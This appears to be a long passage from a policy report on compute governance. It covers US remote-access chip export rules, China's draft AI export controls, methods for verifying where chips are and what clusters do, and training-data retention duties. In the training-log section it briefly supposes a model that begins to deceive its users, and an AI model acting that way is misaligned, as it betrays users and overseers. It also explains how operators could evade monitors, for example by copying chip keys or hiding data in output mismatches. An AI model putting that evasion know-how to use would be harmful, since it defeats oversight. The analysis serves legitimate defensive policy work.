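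The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. This requirement depends on the destination alone, so even a single chip for a local university needs a license. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), the reports must include the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents. Holland & Knight also describes a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties. The Commerce Secretary can add countries.

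The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A foundry now needs a license to deliver certain advanced chips to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized, wherever that designer is. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for companies in Israel, because they cannot qualify as authorized and so avoid the license requirement only if they already have approval.

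### What 12 million TPP can do

National Law Review converted the limit into a number of chips. The last column compares the same scores with the speed limit in the January rule for China.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Below the January speed limit of 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
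| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, a plausible figure for training, that falls to 3 × 10^17. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take about 386 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

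A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the limit, to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. BIS could have set the limit far higher if it had wanted only to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips.

A low limit makes more sense if the aim is to restrict most large-scale AI work. BIS writes that it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models. If one copy of a leading model needs a few dozen chips, 758 H100s could run about twenty copies at once, enough for a sizable commercial service. They could also train a smaller model such as DeepSeek-v2, which took about 10^24 FLOP, in 39 days. A low limit also makes evasion harder, since a customer who combines capacity from unrelated data centers would need many more data centers.

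WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The Diffusion Rule's exception let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a license. But exceeding the new limit is still possible with a license, so the effect on Chinese companies will depend largely on how many licenses BIS grants.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 applies to a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not if the same company rents them in Texas. This is a large gap in a rule meant to deny computing power to Chinese developers, because the United States has most of the world's supply.

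### Whether BIS may license a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. Because someone who rents a chip remotely receives only the results of its calculations, BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts.

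BIS now relies on its power over the hardware. Its legal argument is strongest for new shipments, because export law has long let BIS require a license for goods when the seller knows of a particular use. The argument is weaker for chips already in place, since it depends on treating a new customer's login as a transfer of the machine. It is most doubtful for existing services, where nothing is shipped and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day license would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is future export restrictions, which suggests that BIS expects to rely on operators' need for more chips to secure compliance.

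BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act makes its position harder to defend. The bill, which has not become law, would extend export controls to remote use through cloud services. Together with the opinions of 2009 and 2014, BIS's support for it is evidence that the agency thought it needed a new statute, although an agency may also ask for clearer wording of a power it already has.

The dispute also covers past exports. A provision from 2023, section 744.23(a)(3), requires a license for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this phrase always covered a data center where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

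This reading has some merit when an operator builds a data center to serve one Chinese tenant, because the operator arguably bought the chips for that tenant. But a cloud company with many customers had little reason to expect a 50% test, and BIS's older opinions suggested that renting out capacity was lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review describes the reading as retroactive. If BIS tries to punish a company for contracts from 2024, a court may have to decide whether the company had fair notice.

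The old and new provisions apply to different data centers. If a center with 200 H100s rents 120 of them to a Chinese company, it is far below 12 million TPP, but the older provision applies because the customer uses more than half the compute. If a center with 100,000 H100s rents 1% of them to the same company, it stays below the older provision's 50% threshold but exceeds the new limit. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition and still give Chinese customers more than six times the compute that section 744.24 allows without a license.

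### Enforcement and the industry's objections

Licensing works only on companies that apply. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China suggests that many got past earlier controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are well above the January limit, turned up in a data center used by China Telecom. The new rule addresses this problem indirectly, by requiring licenses for the five countries and collecting monthly reports on sales to American companies there.

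BIS may not have the means to use that information well. IAPS repeats a description of the bureau's enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel" and doubts that it could detect who is using a chip remotely. The November rule shifts much of the work to suppliers, who must collect records of the data center's checks on its customers, so honest suppliers will probably refuse some suspicious buyers. But if a data center operator lies convincingly, the supplier will have records showing that it didn't know about a forbidden use. Technical checks on where chips are could make such lies harder, but the rule relies on documents.

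Law firms that advise the industry object mainly to the rule's cost and uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that operators must find a reliable way to measure the TPP each customer can use, which is difficult when many customers share machines. The rule is unclear about whether an operator must add up the use of separate Chinese customers. If so, eight unrelated companies with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Operators may also have to renegotiate contracts to learn who their customers' customers are.

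The government defends the ownership checks by saying that a company could otherwise avoid the rule through a restructuring or a spinoff. On the wider burden, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centers in allied countries can still use American chips, and need to worry about section 744.24 only if they have restricted customers. This is true of the license itself, but every foreign data center that buys advanced chips will have to answer the supplier's questions. A stronger objection is that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", because operators have a deadline to meet and BIS could fix the problem with one sentence.

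Critics disagree over whether the government should tighten controls or allow more sales, and it has done both within a year. President Trump defended sales of chips below the most advanced level as "a good thing" on the day BIS presented the November rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### China's draft controls

China has proposed its own export controls, which treat remote use differently. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through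 a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

The United States wants to limit access to computing power, but a customer who rents a cluster can train any model on it, so remote use gives away much of what the export ban was meant to withhold. China's aim is to keep control of its models. When a customer sends questions to a Chinese model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so China can exempt this kind of access and let its companies go on selling abroad. But a Chinese developer that wants to run a restricted model on servers near its foreign customers would need a Chinese license for the model, and if those servers use enough American chips, the data center may need an American license too.

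## Checking where chips are and what clusters do

The November rule relies on documents from suppliers and data centers, and compute thresholds rely on self-reported figures from developers. A regulator could check both against evidence from the machines. The least intrusive evidence is the records cloud companies already keep for billing. More intrusive methods locate a chip, count its operations from the inside, or record all data entering and leaving a building.

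### What cloud companies already know

A company that rents out chips can see things about its customers' work that a government can't. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies use their position to help regulate AI in four ways. They would protect the models on their machines from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they check identities and refuse some customers.

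The proposal also covers developers that own their clusters, since they could otherwise avoid oversight by calling their training internal use. But a company like Google would be keeping records on itself, which would be a much weaker check than having an outside cloud provider keep them.

The chip types and chip-hours on a customer's bill set an upper limit on its compute. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 60 days at full speed would perform about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 4.1 × 10^25, well below it. The bill alone therefore can't show whether the customer crossed the threshold, but the provider often has usage data that can narrow the range.

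Classifiers that use signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, according to Ansari. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

Even with honest customers, a classifier that is 95% accurate could raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both training runs and other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A regulator could avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at very large jobs, which are few. Ansari describes one such scheme, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours, without seeing code or data, and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold.

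These records do not show what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not verify such details without direct access to the customer's code and data.

Usage records can still contain trade secrets. A rival may be able to work out when to expect the next model from the size and timing of a training run, and the company renting out the computing power is sometimes a rival, as SpaceX is to Anthropic. A rule that made cloud companies collect more records would need to limit who inside the company could see them. Ansari adds that European privacy law complicates sending such data to the United States.

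The United States nearly adopted a general duty of this kind. Executive Order 14110 directed cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* still described stricter customer checks as something the Remote Access Security Act would require if Congress passed it. The November rule requires suppliers to ask about customer checks, but only at foreign data centers.

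Electricity meters are less intrusive still. At about 1,000 watts per chip, the 32,500 H100s needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw over 32 megawatts, which a utility would notice. The 758 H100s that exceed the November rule's limit would draw less than one megawatt. Inspectors also can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Meter readings are more useful for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a violation.

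### Measuring where a chip is

Export papers show where a chip was supposed to go. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips that reached China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. Location checks would show the authorities where a chip is after delivery.

A chip's internet address is weak evidence of where the chip is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s at addresses that location databases place in China, and these chips were the basis for the report about China Telecom. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava called address-based location "not definitive" because a relay can make traffic seem to come from another country.

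Signal delay is harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

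maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route is a radio link. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

Either limit rules out mainland China if the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 2,000 km away. Neither would rule it out from Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A reply there would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network equipment may not be that fast unless the server is very close to the data center. A regulator can narrow the area further by using several servers, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

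According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, a dishonest owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, and a suspiciously large possible area is a warning sign. But a congested network or an indirect cable route also enlarges the area. If an honest data center in Kuala Lumpur takes 25 milliseconds to reply, the signal could have traveled up to 2,500 km each way through fiber, a range that includes part of southern China. A slow reply is therefore a reason to measure again or send an inspector, but a poor basis for a penalty.

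The method also depends on keeping the chip's identifying key secret. If someone copied the key to another device, the server would locate that device instead of the chip. Ansari rates delay checks in software as possible in the near term and cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Versions with strong protection against tampering still need research.

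### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells a tool that can do part of this. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to collect data about the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It can also confirm cryptographically that hardware from the two newest chip generations is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the tool records how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. It could therefore reveal something about a cluster's work as well as its location.

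The tool was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia then required companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it.

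TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said what happens if a customer refuses. Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs are in use in approved countries, so the tool covers at most about 1% of them, and the customers with the most to hide are probably not among its early users.

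Congress may soon require chip location checks. The Chip Security Act had not passed as of December 4, 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

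*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text of the act, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. The department could choose signal-based checks, on-site audits or statements from the companies. If it accepted company statements alone, the act would add little to the paperwork that exporters already file.

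Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits. The criticism is fair because an operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

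Nvidia's decision to require its own tool is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show how well the tool works against an owner who wants to fool it. The trade groups want proof at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because the groups also oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. A trial on licensed exports to a few high-risk countries could supply much of the missing evidence.

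Cost is a weaker objection. A September 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signal-based checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Any added software can also create security problems. Lava found the B300s because operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, where anyone could query it for chip models and serial identifiers. The tool also had a serious flaw that let an outsider crash the monitoring. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, and Nvidia denies that they could.

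Nvidia's strongest objection is to remote shutdown. In August 2025 it argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That argument is much weaker against a location check, which only needs the chip to answer a message. The Chip Security Act would not require a way to disable chips, but Foster plans to propose such a requirement next year, in a bill that would require each advanced chip to verify its license before connecting.

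### Which hardware checks exist today

Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware-related mechanisms, including checking a chip's location, on a four-point scale. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify a company's claims and seven enforce rules. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power meters, on-site inspections, cutting off cloud customers |
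| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, location checks in software, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Secure operation counters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | A lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run |

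Most of the deployable tools are administrative or work well only when the owner cooperates. Most of the tools that could catch an uncooperative owner still need research. Ansari rates workload classifiers, for example, as deployable with cooperative cloud companies but only near-term against customers who try to fool them.

An operation counter on the chip would let regulators check the compute totals that developers report. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner.

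One proposed replacement puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops working properly unless the owner obtains a new signed license. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this estimate is too optimistic, because protection against physical attacks would need extra circuits.

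Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began now, the counters would be common between mid-2032 and late 2034. A regulator that needs to check training runs before then will have to use cloud records and inspections.

Other proposals would fill the gaps in cloud records. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even their owner can't read. In principle, a developer could use it to prove that a safety test had run without revealing the model. But the versions Ansari surveyed worked on a single GPU, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Training records could also serve as evidence if the developer kept checkpoints, so that an inspector could repeat short stretches of training and compare the results.

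How secure these devices need to be depends on the opponent. A company that wants to avoid a reporting duty will mostly look for software flaws, but a government laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits. Doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical, so Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering instead of hardware that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. This standard seems sensible if someone regularly inspects a sample of the chips.

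### Recording a data center's traffic

A regulator that can't trust the chips in a data center could monitor the data passing through its cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for a data center's connection to the outside world. The device is meant for international agreements in which neither side would trust equipment built by the other.

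All traffic between the cluster and the outside would pass through the device. It would calculate hashes of the content, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and send only those to the inspector. The data center would keep the full content. The inspector could later pick some hashes and require the data center to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. That facility would rerun the declared work and check that the output matched the recorded output, without showing the data to the inspector.

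The inspector would not have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of k records includes at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking a sample of 3,200 would catch the operator about 96% of the time. The number of checks does not grow with the amount of traffic, which makes the method practical for very large clusters. However, the operator must keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires, so more traffic means more storage.

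The inspector must be sure that the operator isn't hiding messages in the traffic, and the operator must be sure that the device isn't leaking trade secrets to the inspector. The device therefore overwrites unused fields in each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can control them. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other's equipment.

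The design can't show whether the declared work was legal, which is a separate question for the secure facility. It also doesn't directly detect secret work inside the cluster. It is meant to stop the results from getting out, so a secret training run could go ahead as long as the model stayed in the building. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding similar devices on the cables inside the cluster.

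The largest known route for leaking data is the model's answers. When the secure facility repeats a calculation, rounding differences can change the output, so the inspector has to accept small mismatches. An operator could hide information in those mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per output token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

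An inspector who tolerated only smaller mismatches would wrongly accuse honest operators more often. It is better to make the calculations exactly repeatable, as some developers have already done under fixed conditions.

Nobody has built and tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that performs some of the device's functions at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a finished device would work only if inspectors made sure the building had no other connection, such as a hidden radio.

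### Sites that nobody has declared

Cloud records and network devices cover only the sites a regulator knows about. The largest sites are hard to hide from grid monitoring and satellite images, as Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and infrared cameras can also pick up their heat.

Training spread over many small sites would be harder to detect. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting (tracing the money spent on hardware) and thresholds based on a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. A threshold based only on speed can miss a group of slower chips with enough memory to hold a large model.

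The Senate has passed a whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. People who report illegal chip exports could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and a credible report would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill went to the House in May 2026. It covers export violations, so an engineer who reported an undeclared cluster of legally bought chips would get no reward.

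## Duties to keep training data and development records

An inspector can use power meters, location checks and traffic recorders to learn how much work a cluster did and where. Finding out what data a model was trained on, or why it misbehaved a year after release, requires records that the developer made at the time and kept. AI laws in the European Union and several American states require developers to keep certain documents about their models, usually for five or ten years, but none requires them to keep the training data.

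### Four kinds of record

People use "data retention" to mean keeping any of at least four things, and a duty to keep one may not help someone who needs another.

The training dataset is the actual material used to train a model, such as web pages, books, code and examples written by paid workers. A publisher suing over copyright wants to search the dataset for its articles. An auditor might search it for instructions for making weapons, or for questions from a test on which the developer later reported a high score.

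A dataset description covers where the data came from, how much there was and how the developer filtered it. Rightsholders and companies that build products on the model can use the description without seeing the data, but they cannot check it.

Training logs record the settings of a run, the order of the data, the model's errors during training and any hardware failures. After an incident, an investigator could test a series of checkpoints to find when the model began to deceive its users, then use the logs to identify the data used at that point.

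The last kind of record is users' conversations with the finished model. Unlike the other records, these mainly expose information about the user. A developer's security staff search them for abuse, such as a hacking project spread over several weeks. Police and parties to lawsuits want them as evidence, and developers want them as new training data.

### Documentation in the European Union

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. According to the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024), the documentation must cover the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider cleaned and filtered that data. How much detail is required depends on the model's size and risk.

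The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign it commit to keeping every version of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. Article 54 of the Act requires providers outside the EU to have their authorized representative in the EU keep a copy for ten years.

The code's standard form allows general documentation. It recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. For the origin of the data, the provider ticks boxes such as "web crawling", "user data" and "synthetic data". These answers would help a regulator decide what to ask next, but they are not detailed enough to reconstruct a training run. The form also asks for evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a hash of the model file,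 which lets a regulator confirm years later which model the documents describe.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code requires signatories to keep additional documentation for models with systemic risk. They must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its market release. They must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This information includes an analysis of the causes and the inputs that led to the harmful output, so signatories may have to keep parts of a user's conversation for years.

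### The public summary of training content

The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its format. Providers list large public datasets, describe private ones and disclose whether they trained on their own users' data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary also includes the web crawlers' names and collection period, which should help rightsholders judge whether the provider followed EU copyright rules on text and data mining.

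The provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by amount of data collected, PYMNTS reports. If a provider scraped two million domains, the list would have 200,000 names. A small website would probably not be on it, even if the provider had copied every page. Small and medium-sized providers need to list only 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to Pinsent Masons.

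The template also protects trade secrets. A provider that obtained a private dataset from a third party, without a commercial license from the rightsholders, must name the dataset only if its use is already publicly known. Otherwise, a general description is enough. This exception weakens the summary for the datasets that rightsholders would find hardest to discover otherwise.

### The state laws

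California's AB 2013, a training data law separate from SB 53, has similar aims. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before making a system available to Californians. The California Legislature's *California § 3111* lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which can be a general range), the dates of collection, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law doesn't require developers to keep the datasets or the records behind the summary, so a developer could comply and then delete everything needed to check the posted figures. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) adds that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

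The frontier laws deal with safety documents. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets developers remove trade secrets and other sensitive information from the documents they publish, but requires them to keep the removed information for five years. The amended law on the New York State Senate's website has the same rule. Neither law specifies when the five years begin. New York's list of violations that carry a civil penalty omits failure to keep the information, so the duty may be hard to enforce there.

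Illinois copied the five-year rule and added annual outside audits from 2028. A large developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep safety protocols for the same period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a similar period for audit reports in the version of the act that New York has since replaced.

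### The periods in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill combines these approaches. It would apply the Illinois period to large developers' annual audit reports. A developer that removes information from a published document would have to keep that information for five years from publication. Top-tier companies and the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess them would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years after the assessment.

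These periods can end at very different times. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2028 and withdraws it in January 2032. The developer could discard information removed from the release report in January 2033, a year after the withdrawal. It would have to keep an audit report until at least January 2037, and possibly much longer, because the U.S. House of Representatives' text refers to "a frontier model of such developer". Read literally, that phrase means a company that always has some frontier model on the market can never discard an audit report.

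| Rule | Record | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model documentation, including old versions | 10 years after market release | Applies to signatories |
| EU code, systemic-risk models | Descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after market release | Applies to signatories |
| EU code, systemic-risk models | Information about serious incidents | 5 years | Applies to signatories |
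| California SB 53 | Information removed from published documents | 5 years | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Information removed from published documents | 5 years | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information removed from published documents | 5 years | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit reports | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audit reports | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Bill |
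| FRONTIER Act | Information removed from published documents | 5 years from publication | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment reports and supporting materials | 5 years from completion | Bill |

The bill's phrase "supporting materials" comes closest to covering training records. An IVO may ask for any records and systems it reasonably needs, and if it relied on a training log to reach its conclusion, the log arguably counts as supporting material for its report. Applying the phrase to the whole dataset would be a stretch. A regulation could define the phrase, but the bill doesn't require one.

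The duty to keep assessment materials is also weaker than it looks, because the bill's list of violations by top-tier developers omits the paragraph on it. Developers could, however, pay up to $1 million a day for failing to keep an audit report or removed information. An IVO that discarded its copies of the assessment materials could lose its license for breaching its duties, so the evidence is safest if the IVO has a full set. But the developer may restrict which files leave its premises, and could then have the only copy of the most sensitive ones.

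Another gap in the rules concerns models that a company never releases. The EU periods for keeping documentation start when a model is placed on the market, and the American rules on information removed from documents apply only to documents that a developer publishes. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to keep the test results behind those summaries. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, replace it and delete the model's records.

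### What it would cost to keep everything

Storage costs are a weak argument against keeping the text used to train a model. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so:

dataset = 15 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

A full checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per parameter. Four hold the weight itself, and eight hold two running averages that the training procedure uses to decide the next adjustment:

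checkpoint = 400 × 10^9 parameters × 12 bytes = 4.8 terabytes

The dataset and 100 checkpoints together take up 540 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for ordinary cloud storage, the developer would pay about $130,000 a year, or $1.3 million over ten years. Slower archive storage is much cheaper. Training the model at 40% of peak speed takes about 25 million H100-hours, which would cost $50 million at $2 an hour, so ten years of ordinary storage would add less than 3% to the training cost.

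Raw web pages can take up many times more space than the text a developer filters from them, and video is far larger than text. Developers also run thousands of experiments that never lead to a product. A duty to keep every file from these experiments would be expensive and would produce an archive that few inspectors could use. The case is much stronger for keeping the final dataset, code and selected checkpoints of models that a company released or used widely internally.

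### Testing a claim about how a model was trained

Suppose a developer says that it trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and that none of them came from stolen medical records. An outsider can't confirm this by talking to the model, because a model may have learned from a record without ever repeating it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more direct way, which they called "proof of training data". The developer would show that a particular dataset and training procedure really produced a particular set of weights. A check along these lines could work as follows:

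1. During training, the developer calculates hashes of the dataset, the order of the data, the code and each checkpoint, and gives the hashes to an outside party. This commits the developer to those exact files.
2. When someone questions the claim, the developer opens the files to a verifier in a secure facility. The verifier recalculates the hashes and compares them with the originals.
3. The verifier checks that the weights at the start came from random numbers that the developer could not choose freely. Otherwise the developer could have started from a model already trained on the forbidden data.
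4. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training from there with the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model that customers actually use.

If all of this succeeds, the verifier can search the dataset for medical records. It can also count the tokens and work out the training compute, which would let a regulator check whether the model crossed a legal threshold.

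Step 4 is expensive. With 100 checkpoints, each stretch of training is 1% of the run, and repeating one would cost about $500,000 at the prices above. If five of the 100 stretches involved secret data, a verifier who repeated 20 at random, for about $10 million, would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints would reduce the cost of repeating a stretch to $50,000 but raise storage costs to more than $1 million a year.

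Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore looked for tests that need less computing than repeating the training. One uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. The verifier measures the model's errors on a passage at two neighboring checkpoints. If the developer trained the model on that passage between the two checkpoints, the errors should fall more than they do for similar passages the model hasn't seen yet. This requires only running the model, so a verifier can test many passages and find ones that the developer listed but never used. The test is much less useful for detecting a small amount of secret extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. Repeating the training is still the better test for that.

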